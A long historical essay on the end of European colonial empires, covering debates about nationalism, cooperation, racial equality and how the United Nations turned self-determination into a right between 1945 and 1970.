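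In the preface to the second edition of *Imagined Communities* (1991), Anderson accepted that he had oversimplified how people in the colonies copied the model and had neglected the role of the local colonial state. He added a chapter on how officials had unintentionally defined the future nations through censuses, maps and museums. He drew its evidence entirely from Southeast Asia and was unsure how far it applied elsewhere.

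### Clerks, chiefs and soldiers

The discontent of educated clerks mattered more because empires relied on them. The British historian Ronald Robinson argued in the 1970s and 1980s that European empires depended on local collaborators, whose cooperation helped create and sustain the empires and eventually contributed to their end. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues revive his theory in *Cooperation and Empire*, but they object to the word "collaboration" because it recalls Europeans who worked for the Nazis and implies treason to nations that often did not yet exist. They prefer "cooperation" for most cases, while warning that the word can make an exploitative relationship sound friendly.

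Anderson's figures for the Dutch East Indies show the scale of this dependence. In 1928 the colonial state employed almost 250,000 local people, who made up 90 percent of its staff. Most of the rest came from the Netherlands. If the local employees had all stayed at home, the government could not have afforded to replace them with Dutchmen, who earned far more, since salaries and pensions already took half of its spending. Yet the Indies had many Europeans by colonial standards. Dutch officials there were proportionally nine times as numerous as English officials in the parts of India that Britain ruled directly.

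These numbers show that the state needed its local staff as a group, not that any one clerk had power over it. Anderson notes that several colonies already had educated people without jobs, so a clerk who resigned in protest was easy to replace. The threat to the state was many people refusing together, which again raises Kuran's problem of knowing what others will do. His model also weights each person's refusal, so that a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district.

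People could cooperate with colonial rulers without believing in their right to rule. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughal emperors and the rulers of Bengal, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. But he also described how the East India Company's corrupt officials were draining Bengal of its wealth, and was convinced that the British would never understand the country well enough to govern it to mutual benefit. Men like him might stay for the salary or because they saw no alternative, and could leave when a better option appeared. Written declarations of loyalty are weak evidence of belief, because colonial agents wanted them to show to the government at home and to rival powers and, as Bührer and colleagues point out, often obtained them by force.

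Chiefs were a different kind of intermediary, because people had reasons to obey them besides the colonial government's backing. Bührer and colleagues count their displacement among the main causes of decolonization, arguing that colonial states lost touch with their subjects when they began replacing chiefs with bureaucracies in the late nineteenth century. If so, the effect was slow, since most of these states lasted another half century or more. It probably threatened colonial rule only in combination with the process Anderson describes. The educated clerks who replaced chiefs as intermediaries had no following of their own to offer the government and were more likely than chiefs to have read about national independence.

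When cooperation failed, colonial governments usually turned to force, which also depended on local people because much of a colonial army came from the colony. Some governments found soldiers elsewhere. Just after the Second World War, British forces held colonies for European powers that had been defeated and could not yet return. Losing local support therefore did not end colonial rule at once, but the metropole had to spend more money and use more of its own or its allies' troops to maintain it.

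### Tesser's objection

The political scientist Lynn Tesser thinks most of the unrest before independence was not nationalist, contrary to what this account has assumed so far. In *Rethinking the End of Empire*, a survey of the waves of new states between 1770 and 1970, Tesser argues that nationalism was usually the pursuit of a small elite. Ordinary people, and even most local elites, identified with a religion, a region or a social rank. Many activists asked for land, religious freedom, local autonomy or equal pay for equal work across the empire. Even a demand for "complete independence" sometimes meant autonomy within the empire.

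She reverses Anderson's argument to explain the appearance of nationalism. The model existed, she says, mainly in the minds of observers in the imperial capitals and in other states. Officials who thought themselves more civilized than their subjects felt little need to study local politics. When a few activists used nationalist language, these officials took the whole population to be nationalist, and some exaggerated this for their own purposes. The great powers then responded to very different kinds of unrest in the same way, by recognizing a new autonomous territory or state. This gave people with other aims a reason to ask for autonomy or statehood.

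Thomas and Thompson (2018), in *Rethinking Decolonization*, support much of this. They warn against starting from the known end of the empires and looking back for its causes, because doing so leaves out moderates and rejected alternatives. They find that nationalist mobilization was rarely as total, or as easy to identify at the time, as it later seemed. But they also hold that for many people, opposing colonialism did demand a complete break.

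An obvious objection to Tesser is that people living under a repressive government had good reason to keep quiet about wanting independence. Kuran's theory gives this objection some support, since it predicts that people who privately want the regime gone will profess loyalty in public. Tesser answers that historians have found good grounds for doubting that most people consistently thought of themselves as members of one nation, and she cites studies of Algeria, Morocco and Spanish America that rebut the idea of the concealed nationalist. Her answer seems right on method, because anyone who treats silence as hidden nationalism can find nationalism everywhere. Kuran himself warns that historians project the conflicts a revolution exposes back into the past as long-standing trends. Still, people may have hidden something other than nationalism, since a farmer could conceal a wish to be rid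 of the district officer without having any opinion about the nation.

Tesser's claim that nationalists were few is more persuasive than her claim that they mattered little. Her argument covers two centuries and several continents, and it fits some colonies badly. The Koreans who rose in 1919 wanted Japan to leave, and Indonesian youth organizations swore an oath to a single nation in 1928, long before any great power offered them a state. A small group could also be decisive if it included the people who staffed the administration and had a demand that others could support. Even if she is right that officials misread the unrest, the idea of national self-determination helped end colonial rule, though partly through what rulers believed about their subjects.

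### Equality and federation within the empire

Some of the best-known critics of colonial rule wanted to stay in a reformed empire. In 1946 Aimé Césaire, a poet and politician who would soon write a famous attack on colonialism, backed the law that made Martinique a department of France, with the same formal status as those on the mainland. Léopold Senghor of Senegal hoped to join African territories and France in a federation of equals. Tocqueville21's *The Rise and Fall of Self-Determination* (2022), a review of a book by the political theorist Adom Getachew, reports her explanation that such men wanted to escape the weakness of small independent states and demanded an equal share of the wealth the colonies had helped to produce.

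Both men were asking for an end to rule by one people over another, and they thought equal citizenship could achieve this as well as separation could. They were not conceding that France had a right to rule over Africans or West Indians. The demand was awkward for the French government because it had long presented its empire as a civilizing mission, and refusing equality would show that the mission had limits.

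Granting equal citizenship would have been very expensive. Equal citizens could ask for equal wages, schools and pensions, and they could vote. Édouard Herriot, a former prime minister, warned in 1946 that France might become the colony of its former colonies. France could absorb Martinique and Guadeloupe because they were small, but West and Equatorial Africa were too large. Independence freed France from an obligation that grew with every successful claim. This is probably the main reason French politicians who had once insisted on keeping the empire together became willing to let the African territories go.

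African politicians were divided as well. Senghor wanted the territories of French West Africa to stay together, but in 1956 France gave more power to each territory's government. Leaders of the richer territories, above all Côte d'Ivoire, did not want to subsidize the rest. Anderson's account of schools and careers helps explain why they thought in terms of territories. The best pupils from all over French West Africa had studied together at the William Ponty school near Dakar and remained friends, but they went home to separate administrations and became the leaders of separate countries.

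Federations that excluded the metropole ran into similar trouble. Britain set up the West Indian Federation in 1958, joining ten Caribbean territories under a central government with few powers and no revenue of its own. Eric Williams of Trinidad wanted to strengthen it, but Norman Manley of Jamaica led the opposition, and the federation had dissolved by 1962. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's president, proposed a union of African states with a strong central government. According to Tocqueville21, Nnamdi Azikiwe of Nigeria feared that it would undermine the independence nationalists had just secured. Senghor brought Senegal and neighboring French Sudan to independence as a single state, the Mali Federation, in June 1960, but Senegal left two months later.

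## Racial equality and the end of the civilizing claim

French governments could refuse Senghor's federation of equals because of its cost, but they also had to justify denying most Africans the vote. They usually did so by claiming that colonized peoples were less capable than Europeans of governing themselves. *Discourse on Colonialism* (Césaire, 1955) collected versions of this claim from respectable French writers. In 1871 the philosopher Ernest Renan divided humanity into a Chinese race of workers, a black race of tillers of the soil and a European race of "masters and soldiers". Albert Sarraut, a former governor-general of Indochina, told trainee officials that it was childish to defend a people's right to its land if this left resources idle "in the hands of incompetents". Ernest Psichari, who served as a soldier in Africa, wrote that a race loses its superiority when it stops believing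 in it, so he had to believe himself superior to the Baya people.

In January 1955 a writer named Piron complained in a Belgian colonial review that anthropologists were destroying the old relation of civilized man to savage. He wrote that colonization had rested on that hierarchy, "crude no doubt, but firm and clear". Because Piron sided with the colonizers, his complaint is good evidence that their case depended on inequality.

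The critics' case had two premises and a conclusion:

1. One people may rule another only if the other cannot govern itself.
2. Colonized peoples are not inferior to their rulers in the capacity for self-government.
3. So colonial rule is not justified.

Anyone who defended empire as tutelage had already accepted the first premise, because tutelage assumes a people who need a guardian. Sarraut had not accepted it, since his argument was about who would make use of the land. The problem with the second premise is that "capacity" can mean either what people are born with or what they can do now. A Belgian official could grant that Congolese children were born as able as Belgian ones and still say that a country without trained administrators could not run itself this year. Most of the attack on racial hierarchy between 1919 and 1950 concerned inborn capacity, so it did not answer this defense.

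### Japan's proposal of 1919

Japan was the only non-Western great power at the Paris peace conference. In February 1919 its delegates asked for a clause in the League of Nations Covenant promising foreigners from member states equal treatment regardless of race. The commission drafting the Covenant turned this down. By April the Japanese had dropped the word "race" and asked only that the preamble endorse "the principle of equality of nations and just treatment of their nationals".

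*The Racial Equality Proposal at the 1919 Paris Peace Conference* (Shimazu 1995) traces resistance to the proposal mainly to the Dominions, the self-governing settler countries of the British Empire. Their leaders feared that "equality" would also cover Chinese and Indians, the main targets of their immigration laws. Most of them eventually accepted a softer wording, but Billy Hughes of Australia, who faced an election, stormed out of the meeting. Louis Botha of South Africa privately told the chief Japanese negotiator, Makino Nobuaki, that he thought Hughes was mad, but Britain would not overrule Hughes.

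At the meeting on April 11, Robert Cecil, speaking for Britain, argued that the Japanese amendment was either too vague to have any effect or strong enough to interfere in the domestic affairs of member states. Vittorio Orlando, the Italian prime minister, answered that this might be a good objection to a binding article, but the Japanese wanted only a statement of principle, and rejecting it would look worse than never having raised it. The French delegate called the principle one of indisputable justice. Eleven of the seventeen members present voted in favor: two each from Japan, France and Italy, and one each from Brazil, China, Greece, Serbia and Czechoslovakia. Nobody counted the votes against. Wilson, who chaired the meeting, ruled that the amendment had failed because the vote was not unanimous, although the commission had chosen the League's seat by majority. Shimazu points out that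 Wilson's ruling let the United States block the proposal without openly opposing it.

According to Shimazu, the Japanese government made its racial equality proposal to secure its standing as a great power, protect Japanese emigrants, and help its prime minister defend League membership against skeptics at home. It did not originally intend to demand universal racial equality, and that same spring it was putting down the independence movement in Korea. This is evidence against reading the vote as one on racial equality that the empires lost and then annulled. France and Italy could vote yes and keep their colonies because the text covered only nations in the League and their nationals.

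Cecil argued against the proposal on grounds of sovereignty, and Wilson said he wanted to keep racial prejudice out of the discussion. Neither told the commission that the Japanese were inferior. Australia and the United States had immigration laws that ranked people by race, but their governments already found it awkward to defend the ranking in front of people it insulted.

### Du Bois and the Pan-African Congresses

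While the Japanese were negotiating, W. E. B. Du Bois, an African American scholar and magazine editor, was trying to hold a congress on Africa in Paris. American officials told him it was impossible. He went to Blaise Diagne, the Senegalese deputy who had recruited African troops for France, and Diagne won over the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau. "Don't advertise it," Clemenceau said, "but go ahead." Du Bois tells the story in the history printed with Abrahams' *The Congress in Perspective* (1947). Fifty-seven delegates, twelve of them from Africa, met in February 1919. Most of the delegates were already in France.

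The delegates to the 1919 Pan-African Congress asked for much less than Egyptians or Koreans did that spring. Their resolutions called for an end to slavery and corporal punishment, for schooling, and for land held in trust for Africans. They wanted Africans to take part in government "as fast as their development permits", so that "in time" Africa would be ruled by consent. For "civilized" people of African descent, they demanded equal rights immediately. The delegates accepted that some peoples were more civilized than others, but objected to using skin color as the test. Du Bois also wanted to turn Germany's former colonies into an internationally governed African state, with educated black people among its governors.

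The delegates may have been moderate out of prudence, since they met with French permission and Diagne presided. Two years later Du Bois (1921), in *W. E. B. Du Bois to Charles Evans Hughes*, assured the American secretary of state that the movement contemplated "neither force nor revolution". But he also seems to have believed in much of this moderate program. The second congress, in 1921, declared the "absolute equality of races" and explained that one group might lag a few hundred years behind another in technique or organization without being inferior by nature. It called for immediate local self-government, in many places under "general control and guidance", and so rejected permanent inferiority while accepting colonial supervision for the time being.

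By October 1945, when the fifth congress met in Manchester, this patience had run out. About two hundred delegates attended, many with mandates from trade unions and political organizations. According to the introduction to Padmore's *Colonial and Coloured Unity* (1947), they included Kwame Nkrumah, Jomo Kenyatta and Hastings Banda, who would later lead Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. In the Pan-African Congress' *Congress Resolutions* (1947), the West African delegates dismissed "partnership", "trusteeship" and "guardianship" because these did not serve the people's political wishes, and asked for "complete and absolute Independence". The congress' *Declaration to the Colonial Workers, Farmers and Intellectuals* (1947) also affirmed the right of all peoples to govern themselves, whatever their level of development.

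The delegates of 1919 had argued about which peoples were incapable of self-government. Those of 1945 rejected the premise that a people's right to govern itself depended on its capacity to do so, as did the nationalists who were already claiming self-determination as a natural right in the 1920s. A colonial government could no longer answer that claim by showing that literacy rates were low.

The war had given anti-colonial campaigners a further argument. In the Atlantic Charter of 1941, Britain and the United States promised to respect the right of all peoples to choose their form of government, but Winston Churchill then made clear that he did not intend to liquidate the British Empire. In *Remembering the Fifth Pan-African Congress*, Hogsbjerg describes anger at this double standard at the congress in Manchester. The organizers had already written to the new prime minister, Clement Attlee,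 that condemning German, Japanese and Italian imperialism while condoning Britain's would be "more than dishonest".

### Césaire on Nazism and Fanon on the colonized

Césaire turned the charge of double standards into a theory of what colonization does to the colonizers. He argued that the colonizer, to ease his conscience, gets into the habit of seeing the people he conquers and flogs as animals. The public at home hears of torture in Madagascar or Indochina and accepts it, and each acceptance makes the next easier, until the same methods reach Europe itself, in what Césaire called a boomerang effect. In his account, Hitler applied to Europe "colonialist procedures" that Europeans had tolerated while only Algerians, Indians and Africans suffered them. He concluded that the respectable European held against Hitler "the crime against the white man" rather than the crime against humanity as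 such.

Césaire's explanation of Nazism is doubtful. Britain and France had far larger and older empires than Germany, which had lost its colonies by 1919, and neither produced a comparable regime. But Césaire also argued from consistency, and that argument doesn't depend on what caused Nazism. If conquest, forced labor and rule by a master race were wrong in Poland, a defender of the empire had to explain why they were acceptable in Africa. One possible answer was that colonial rule was milder and meant to benefit its subjects. To counter it, Césaire quoted French officers in Algeria on burning houses and cutting off heads. The other answer was that Africans counted for less, which few people wanted to say publicly after 1945.

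Césaire was equally critical of a newer, gentler version of the claim that colonized people were inferior. The psychoanalyst Octave Mannoni had written that the people of Madagascar suffered from a dependency complex and did not want autonomy. Césaire objected that they had revolted in 1947, but Mannoni had already explained the revolt as neurotic. Under this theory, both obedience and rebellion prove that the colonized need a master, so no behavior could count against it.

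Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who later joined the Algerian revolution, also attacked Mannoni in *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952). He accepted that many colonized people felt inferior, but thought the feeling began with their real economic subordination, which they then came to associate with their own skin. A schoolboy in Martinique learned French history as his own and identified with the white heroes of his books. When he arrived in France, he discovered that other people saw him as a black man, with everything they associated with black men. He might respond by perfecting his French and his manners, but white people would still judge whether he had succeeded.

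If Fanon was right, rulers could not use their subjects' lack of confidence as evidence for continued rule, because colonial rule had produced it and more tutelage would produce more. Frazer and Hutchings, in *Drawing the Line Between Violence and Non-Violence in Gandhi and Fanon*, describe how he later came to see colonial violence as pervading the lives of both colonizer and colonized, and violence as the necessary strategy of the colonized. In 1958 he challenged Nkrumah's nonviolence at a conference in Accra.

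Fanon's account of inferiority best fits the educated minority, who had the most contact with French schools and the most reason to care about French opinion. The Indian peasants Guha described may never have accepted their rulers' view of them, and it isn't clear that Algerian villagers did either.

### UNESCO and Bandung

On July 18, 1950, UNESCO published a statement on race by an international panel. JTA's *United Nations Scientific Study Repudiates Racial Theory; Condemns Racial Discrimination* (1950) reported that the statement's first conclusion was that racial discrimination had no basis in biological fact. The signatories argued that all races have similar mental capacities, that mixture between them does no biological harm, and that nations and religious groups do not correspond to races. They called race "less a biological fact than a social myth". According to *UNESCO Statements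 on Race*, no official public body had ever made such a declaration of biological equality.

Some scientists objected to UNESCO's 1950 statement on race, partly because most of the panel that wrote it were social scientists. UNESCO convened a second group, mostly geneticists and physical anthropologists. *The Race Concept* (UNESCO, 1952) printed their revised statement with pages of criticism and moved the 1950 text to an appendix. The second group was warier of calling race a myth, but it too knew of no good evidence that peoples differ in inborn mental capacity. That was enough to undercut the argument for governing colonized peoples because they were inferior, since anyone making that argument had to show the inferiority and could not do so without good evidence.

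In *From Racial Strangers to Ethnic Minorities*, Duedahl credits UNESCO with a major part in changing how people in its member states thought about race during the 1950s. UNESCO probably did more to spread the new view than to create it, because scientific opinion had already been shifting for two decades. The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl, best known for his theory that "primitive" people think without regard to logic, had withdrawn that theory by the end of his life.

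Five years after the statement, twenty-nine Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia. President Sukarno called it the first intercontinental conference of colored peoples in history. Japan attended, as did the Gold Coast, which became independent as Ghana two years later. The final communiqué called colonialism "in all its manifestations" an evil that should end speedily, wording that left unresolved a dispute over whether Soviet rule in Eastern Europe counted. It also listed the equality of all races and all nations among its principles. In 1919 Japan had asked a commission of mostly Western governments to recognize a much weaker principle. At Bandung, governments that Europeans had until recently judged unfit to exist affirmed the stronger one without asking anyone's permission. They were also running states, some well and some badly, which was harder to dispute than the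 anthropologists' statement.

### From "never" to "not yet"

Renan's scheme treated the division between a race of workers and a race of masters as permanent, whereas the League's Covenant spoke of peoples "not yet able" to stand by themselves. The two defenses of colonial rule overlapped for decades. As late as 1950, Jules Romains, a member of the French Academy, published the opinion that the black race would never produce an Einstein. But it became difficult for governments to claim permanent inferiority, especially in front of Indian delegates at the United Nations. Officials who wanted to keep a colony increasingly said that its people were not ready.

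This position was weaker because, like the promise of tutelage, it left only the date of independence in dispute. It also made the rulers answerable for slow progress, since they controlled the preparation. Césaire made this point when he wrote that Africans were demanding schools, roads and ports while colonial Europe refused them or supplied too few.

Each new state also made it harder to justify delaying independence elsewhere. Libya was among the poorest countries in the world when it became independent in 1951, so it was hard to argue that poverty or illiteracy disqualified other territories. Timetables once considered ambitious soon seemed too cautious. In 1955 the Belgian scholar Jef Van Bilsen proposed a thirty-year plan for the emancipation of Belgium's African territories. Many Belgians thought it reckless, but the Congo became independent just five years later, in 1960.

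The claim that a colony was not yet ready for self-government could be true, unlike the claim that it never would be. The Congo had only a handful of university graduates at independence, and its army mutinied within a week. A defender of Belgian rule could fairly say that the country had not been ready. It was harder to argue that more Belgian rule would have prepared it, since Belgium had been responsible for the colony since 1908 and had chosen not to train more graduates.

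### Cause or consequence?

Western governments mostly stopped discriminating by race at home only after they had given up their colonies, which suggests that a new belief in racial equality was not what led them to decolonize. The United States fought Nazi Germany with a segregated army, barred Japanese immigrants from citizenship until 1952, and kept immigration quotas by national origin until 1965. Australia, which had also fought Hitler, finished dismantling its White Australia policy only in 1973. The Manchester congress of 1945 had asked Britain to make racial discrimination a crime. Parliament first outlawed it in places such as hotels and restaurants in 1965, and only as a civil matter. By then Britain had given up most of its African colonies and had passed a law, in 1962, to restrict immigration from the Commonwealth.

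Condemning Nazism did not commit people to racial equality in practice. Du Bois noticed this in San Francisco in 1945, when he heard Jan Smuts, the prime minister of segregated South Africa, plead for including human rights in the preamble of the United Nations Charter.

Influence also ran from decolonization to anti-racism. In December 1952 the American government told its Supreme Court that school segregation was damaging the country's reputation abroad, and each new Asian or African state added to the foreign opinion it had to worry about. S-USIH's *The Rise and Decline of Postimperial “Worldmaking”*, a review of Getachew's book, describes the General Assembly's 1960 declaration on colonialism as a direct blow to a racial hierarchy that the United Nations had until then done relatively little to disturb. By 1960 the former colonies had enough votes to help pass the declaration.

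Even so, anti-racism cannot be only a result of decolonization, because the people demanding independence had been invoking it for decades. Du Bois was writing about the equality of races in 1921, when almost no colony was close to independence, and future heads of government attended the Manchester congress. *Decolonisation and The Erosion of the Imperial Idea* (2021) emphasizes the agency of anti-imperial movements more than the spread of European ideas. The late survival of segregation is also weaker evidence than it looks. White voters in Alabama or Queensland expected to lose from equality and could punish politicians who imposed it, whereas most voters in Britain would hardly notice the loss of Nigeria. The same change in opinion could therefore take effect faster overseas than at home.

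Anti-racism probably took hold first among colonized people, helping to turn their requests for better treatment into a claim of right. It probably affected the rulers mainly by limiting what they could say in public. Few of them needed to become convinced egalitarians to give up the colonies. A French or British voter who still thought Africans inferior could welcome the end of the empire, particularly if the alternative was sharing a parliament with them.

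## How the United Nations turned a principle into a right

Once governments found it awkward to call their subjects inferior, they defended colonial rule mainly by saying that the colonies were not ready for independence. In 1945 no rule of international law ruled out that defense. By the end of 1960 the United Nations General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, had rejected it with no votes against. Most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, so the Assembly could not order a government to leave a colony. But it could declare which reasons for staying were acceptable, and between 1952 and 1970 it accepted fewer and fewer of them.

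### Mandates and the Atlantic Charter

The League of Nations never recognized a right to self-determination. It applied trusteeship only to the former German and Ottoman territories, which became mandates in three classes that plainly followed the standard of civilization. "A" mandates, such as Iraq and Syria, were supposedly nations that needed advice for a while before standing alone. In "B" mandates, mostly former German colonies in Africa, the ruling power governed directly but had to suppress the slave trade and allow freedom of religion. The ruling power could treat a "C" mandate, such as South West Africa, almost as part of its own territory.

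The League of Nations mandates introduced outside inspection of colonial rule. Each power governing a mandate had to send a yearly report to the Permanent Mandates Commission in Geneva, whose members questioned its officials. Inhabitants could petition the commission, but only through the government they were complaining about. The commission could embarrass a government but not overrule it. Iraq was the only mandate to become independent before the Second World War. Most colonies were not mandates, and their rulers still answered to no outside body.

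Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt went further, at least in words, in the Atlantic Charter of August 1941. *Self-Determination and International Law* quotes their promise to let "all peoples" choose their government. A month later Churchill told the House of Commons that the promise concerned the countries under Nazi rule, and that self-government in the British Empire was "quite a separate problem". Rowse, citing Simpson's history, reports that Roosevelt thought all colonies must eventually become independent. Black Americans took the charter to cover Africa.

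By January 1942 twenty-six governments had endorsed the Atlantic Charter, so Churchill could not settle its meaning alone. At first, little came of its promise of self-government. The Baltic republics did not regain their independence, and the victors judged the former dependencies of the defeated states unfit for self-government. When the United States gave the Philippines independence in 1946, it insisted that American citizens and companies have the same investment rights as Filipinos. But anti-colonial campaigners could now quote a sentence that a British prime minister had agreed to and that made no exception for the British Empire.

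### The UN Charter

The League's Covenant had not mentioned self-determination. Article 1(2) of the UN Charter of 1945 lists among the United Nations' purposes developing friendly relations based on "the principle of equal rights and self-determination of peoples". This gave no people a right it could claim against its ruler, and the Charter does not define a people.

The Charter's articles on dependent territories were more specific and less generous. In Article 73 the colonial powers accepted a "sacred trust" to promote the inhabitants' well-being and develop self-government, but the drafters used the word "independence" only for trust territories, which succeeded the mandates and eventually numbered eleven. People in trust territories could petition the United Nations directly, and it sent missions to visit them. Julius Nyerere, later the first head of government of Tanganyika, a trust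 territory, addressed the Trusteeship Council in New York in 1955. For all other colonies, the ruling power had to submit only technical information on economic, social and educational conditions and did not have to report on politics.

A government could support this system and still expect to rule its territories for a long time. In 1944 Australia complained that the great powers were paying too little attention to self-determination and trusteeship. But according to Rowse, when Australia got the chance to shape trusteeship, it stressed how little capacity the people of Papua and New Guinea had to govern themselves.

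### Self-determination in the human rights committees

The Soviet Union tried and failed in 1947–48 to have self-determination declared a human right, citing the supposed autonomy of its own republics. Newly independent states succeeded a few years later. Reus-Smit traces their success to two bodies that were drafting binding human rights covenants, the Commission on Human Rights and the General Assembly's Third Committee. Delegates from India, Pakistan, the Philippines and Lebanon, working with Latin American states, used these bodies to discuss empire, although neither was designed for that purpose.

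United Nations members first had to settle where human rights would apply. The imperial powers, joined by Australia, Canada and the United States, wanted to limit the reach of the human rights covenants in colonies and federal states. The new states defeated this effort. If it had succeeded, a colonial government could have signed a treaty on universal human rights without applying it to its colonial subjects.

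In Reus-Smit's view, self-determination needed a new basis. After 1919 governments had treated it as a claim that ethnic nations in Europe could make. Nazism had discredited claims to ethnic exclusivity, and most colonies contained many ethnic groups. Diplomats from the new states argued instead that people under foreign rule could not secure their human rights. In 1950 Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia proposed that the commission study self-determination as a right. The commission did not act, so the new states asked the Assembly to make it include an article on self-determination in the covenants. The commission then wrote one into each.

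In December 1952 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 637, *The right of peoples and nations to self-determination*, which calls self-determination "a prerequisite to the full enjoyment of all fundamental human rights". The Assembly recommended that colonial powers use plebiscites or other democratic means, preferably under UN supervision, to find out what the inhabitants wanted. It also asked them to report voluntarily on political progress, although Article 73 did not require such reports. But the resolution still assumed a period of tutelage, during which the rulers were to bring local people into government and "prepare them for complete self-government or independence".

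### Was anticolonialism a human rights movement?

The historian Samuel Moyn argues that anticolonialism was not a human rights movement. In his account, human rights became a popular cause only in the 1970s, when activists used them to protect individuals against states, whereas anticolonial leaders had wanted states of their own. He reads the word "prerequisite" in Resolution 637 as ranking the collective right to self-determination above individual rights. Reus-Smit replies that the word means only that individual rights depend on self-determination, not that they matter less.

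Reus-Smit is more convincing about the wording, and India's conduct supports him. When the Soviet Union tried to subordinate civil and political rights to social and economic ones, India answered that it would never agree to "restricting political rights in order to realize social aims". The sponsors of the 1950 motion, Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia, fit his account less well. Neither was newly independent, and Saudi Arabia had abstained on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights two years earlier. Some governments evidently wanted the collective right but had little interest in the individual ones.

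Simpson's history, as Rowse reports it, also gives Moyn some support. Simpson argues that the Universal Declaration was of little use to anticolonial movements, which relied more on the UN Charter's principle of national sovereignty. Human rights could even delay independence, because governments could ask whether a people respected individual rights enough to deserve a state. Moyn is probably right about what most nationalists were fighting for, and Reus-Smit about how their diplomats wrote it into international law. Many of the new states later violated the covenants they had helped to draft. That is weak evidence about their motives in 1950, since governments often abandoned principles once they faced opposition.

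### Resolution 1514

In September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked the UN General Assembly to declare an immediate end to colonialism. Forty-three African and Asian governments spent about four weeks writing their own, more moderate declaration. The Assembly's *947th Plenary Meeting* (1960) records the votes on December 14. Delegates rejected the Soviet draft, then a Soviet amendment to free every colony by the end of 1961. They adopted the African and Asian text as Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions: Australia, Belgium, Britain, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain and the United States.

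India's delegate, C. S. Jha, said the sponsors had left out a deadline because they wanted a statement of principles that people could cite at any time. He also objected that the Soviet amendment called for negotiations, in which a colonial power could introduce conditions. The sponsors' text, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), called for "immediate steps" to transfer all powers "without any conditions or reservations".

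The third paragraph of Resolution 1514 (1960) did the most damage to the case for colonial rule. It states that a people's lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The Assembly thus denied that a shortage of engineers or civil servants entitled the ruler to stay. This removed the last defense that most colonial powers were willing to make in public, along with their authority to judge when a people was ready for independence. Eight years earlier, in Resolution 637, the Assembly had still been asking colonial powers to prepare their colonies.

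Two weeks before the vote, Libya's delegate, Mohieddine Fekini, argued on practical grounds that former colonies had shown they could manage their own affairs. He told the UN General Assembly's *929th Plenary Meeting* (1960) that it was therefore untenable to claim that colonies were unready for independence. His argument was hard to dismiss because Libya itself had been poor at independence.

Britain tried to limit the resolution's reach. Its delegate, David Ormsby-Gore, agreed that unpreparedness should not be a pretext for delaying independence, but he adopted one sponsor's definition of a pretext as "fabricated grounds of unpreparedness", under which genuine unpreparedness could still justify delay. He wanted each colony's people to work out the timing with the administering power, and assumed that the paragraph condemning alien subjugation did not apply to British territories. Canada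 voted for the resolution but also denied that it required independence everywhere at once, regardless of readiness. The text was loose enough to allow such readings, which helps explain why no state voted against it.

Even so, the colonial powers' speeches were defensive. Ormsby-Gore said Britain was proud to be helping create new nations. Portugal's delegate, Vasco Garin, said that almost nobody in the Assembly would defend racial superiority or economic exploitation, and that Portugal certainly did not. Valerian Zorin of the Soviet Union said the colonial powers had not dared to oppose the declaration openly. Since abstaining carried no penalty and the resolution did not bind them, the vote is much better evidence of what these governments thought they could say in front of other states than of what they believed.

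### From declaration to treaty

The next day the Assembly adopted Resolution 1541, mainly to settle which territories a government had to report on. Portugal, which had joined the United Nations in 1955, denied having any colonies and called its possessions overseas provinces. The resolution, printed as the UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members* (1960), set a test that did not depend on what the ruling government called a territory. A territory was presumed to count if it was geographically separate from the country administering it and ethnically or culturally distinct. Economic, legal or historical evidence that it had been arbitrarily placed in a subordinate position strengthened the presumption.

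Resolution 1541 also listed three ways a territory could become fully self-governing: independence, free association with an independent state, or integration into one. A people choosing free association had to remain free to change its mind. Integration required complete equality of citizenship, an informed vote by all adults, and "an advanced stage of self-government with free political institutions". The Assembly therefore kept a test of readiness only for peoples who wanted to join another state, while a colony could claim independence however unprepared it was. The test was a reasonable protection against sham mergers, but it also made a separate state the normal outcome. This weakened the case of politicians like Senghor, who had wanted equality within a larger union.

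In 1966 the Assembly adopted two binding treaties, the covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. Both open with the same article, which begins by declaring that all peoples have the right of self-determination. Ormsby-Gore had objected in 1960 that governments were still arguing over this definition in the covenant negotiations and that the Assembly should not anticipate the result. The covenants came into force in 1976. By then most colonies were independent, so the treaties largely confirmed a change that had already happened.

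In 1970, Resolution 2621 called colonialism a crime and affirmed that colonial peoples could struggle against it by all necessary means. Reus-Smit contrasts the word "crime" with the "sacred trust" of 1945, which had treated colonial powers as guardians with duties. The Assembly now regarded them as offenders whose victims could lawfully fight back. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 2649 (XXV)* (1970), adopted that November, repeated the link with human rights that the new states had made two decades earlier. Portugal and South Africa defied all these resolutions for years.

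### Remaking the world order

In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), Adom Getachew argues that leaders such as Nkrumah and Nyerere treated the right to self-determination as only the first step in a larger project, because they saw empire as a worldwide hierarchy that could survive the end of colonial rule. Ethiopia had been independent and a member of the League of Nations, yet other members questioned its fitness because slavery persisted there, and Italy used this to justify invading it in 1935. A seat at the United Nations therefore did not guarantee a country's freedom. These leaders believed that legal equality had to come first, and they expected regional federations and a fairer world economy to protect it.

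Getachew's account is strongest on the small group of African and Caribbean thinkers she studies, many of whom knew one another. It probably makes anticolonialism as a whole sound more ambitious than it was. Azikiwe resisted Nkrumah's plan for an African union, and many other leaders seem to have wanted a sovereign state and little more. But she is right that several of them expected political independence to mean little without economic power, and United Nations records support this.

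Nkrumah had asked in 1944 whether former colonies would control their own resources. Iran's nationalization of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company in 1951 made the question urgent. Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice, but international law did not clearly settle whether a state's rights over its resources outweighed those of foreign investors. The preamble of Resolution 1514 affirmed that peoples could freely dispose of their natural wealth, but "without prejudice to" obligations arising from economic cooperation and international law. Because of that qualification, foreign investors could cite the clause as easily as new governments could.

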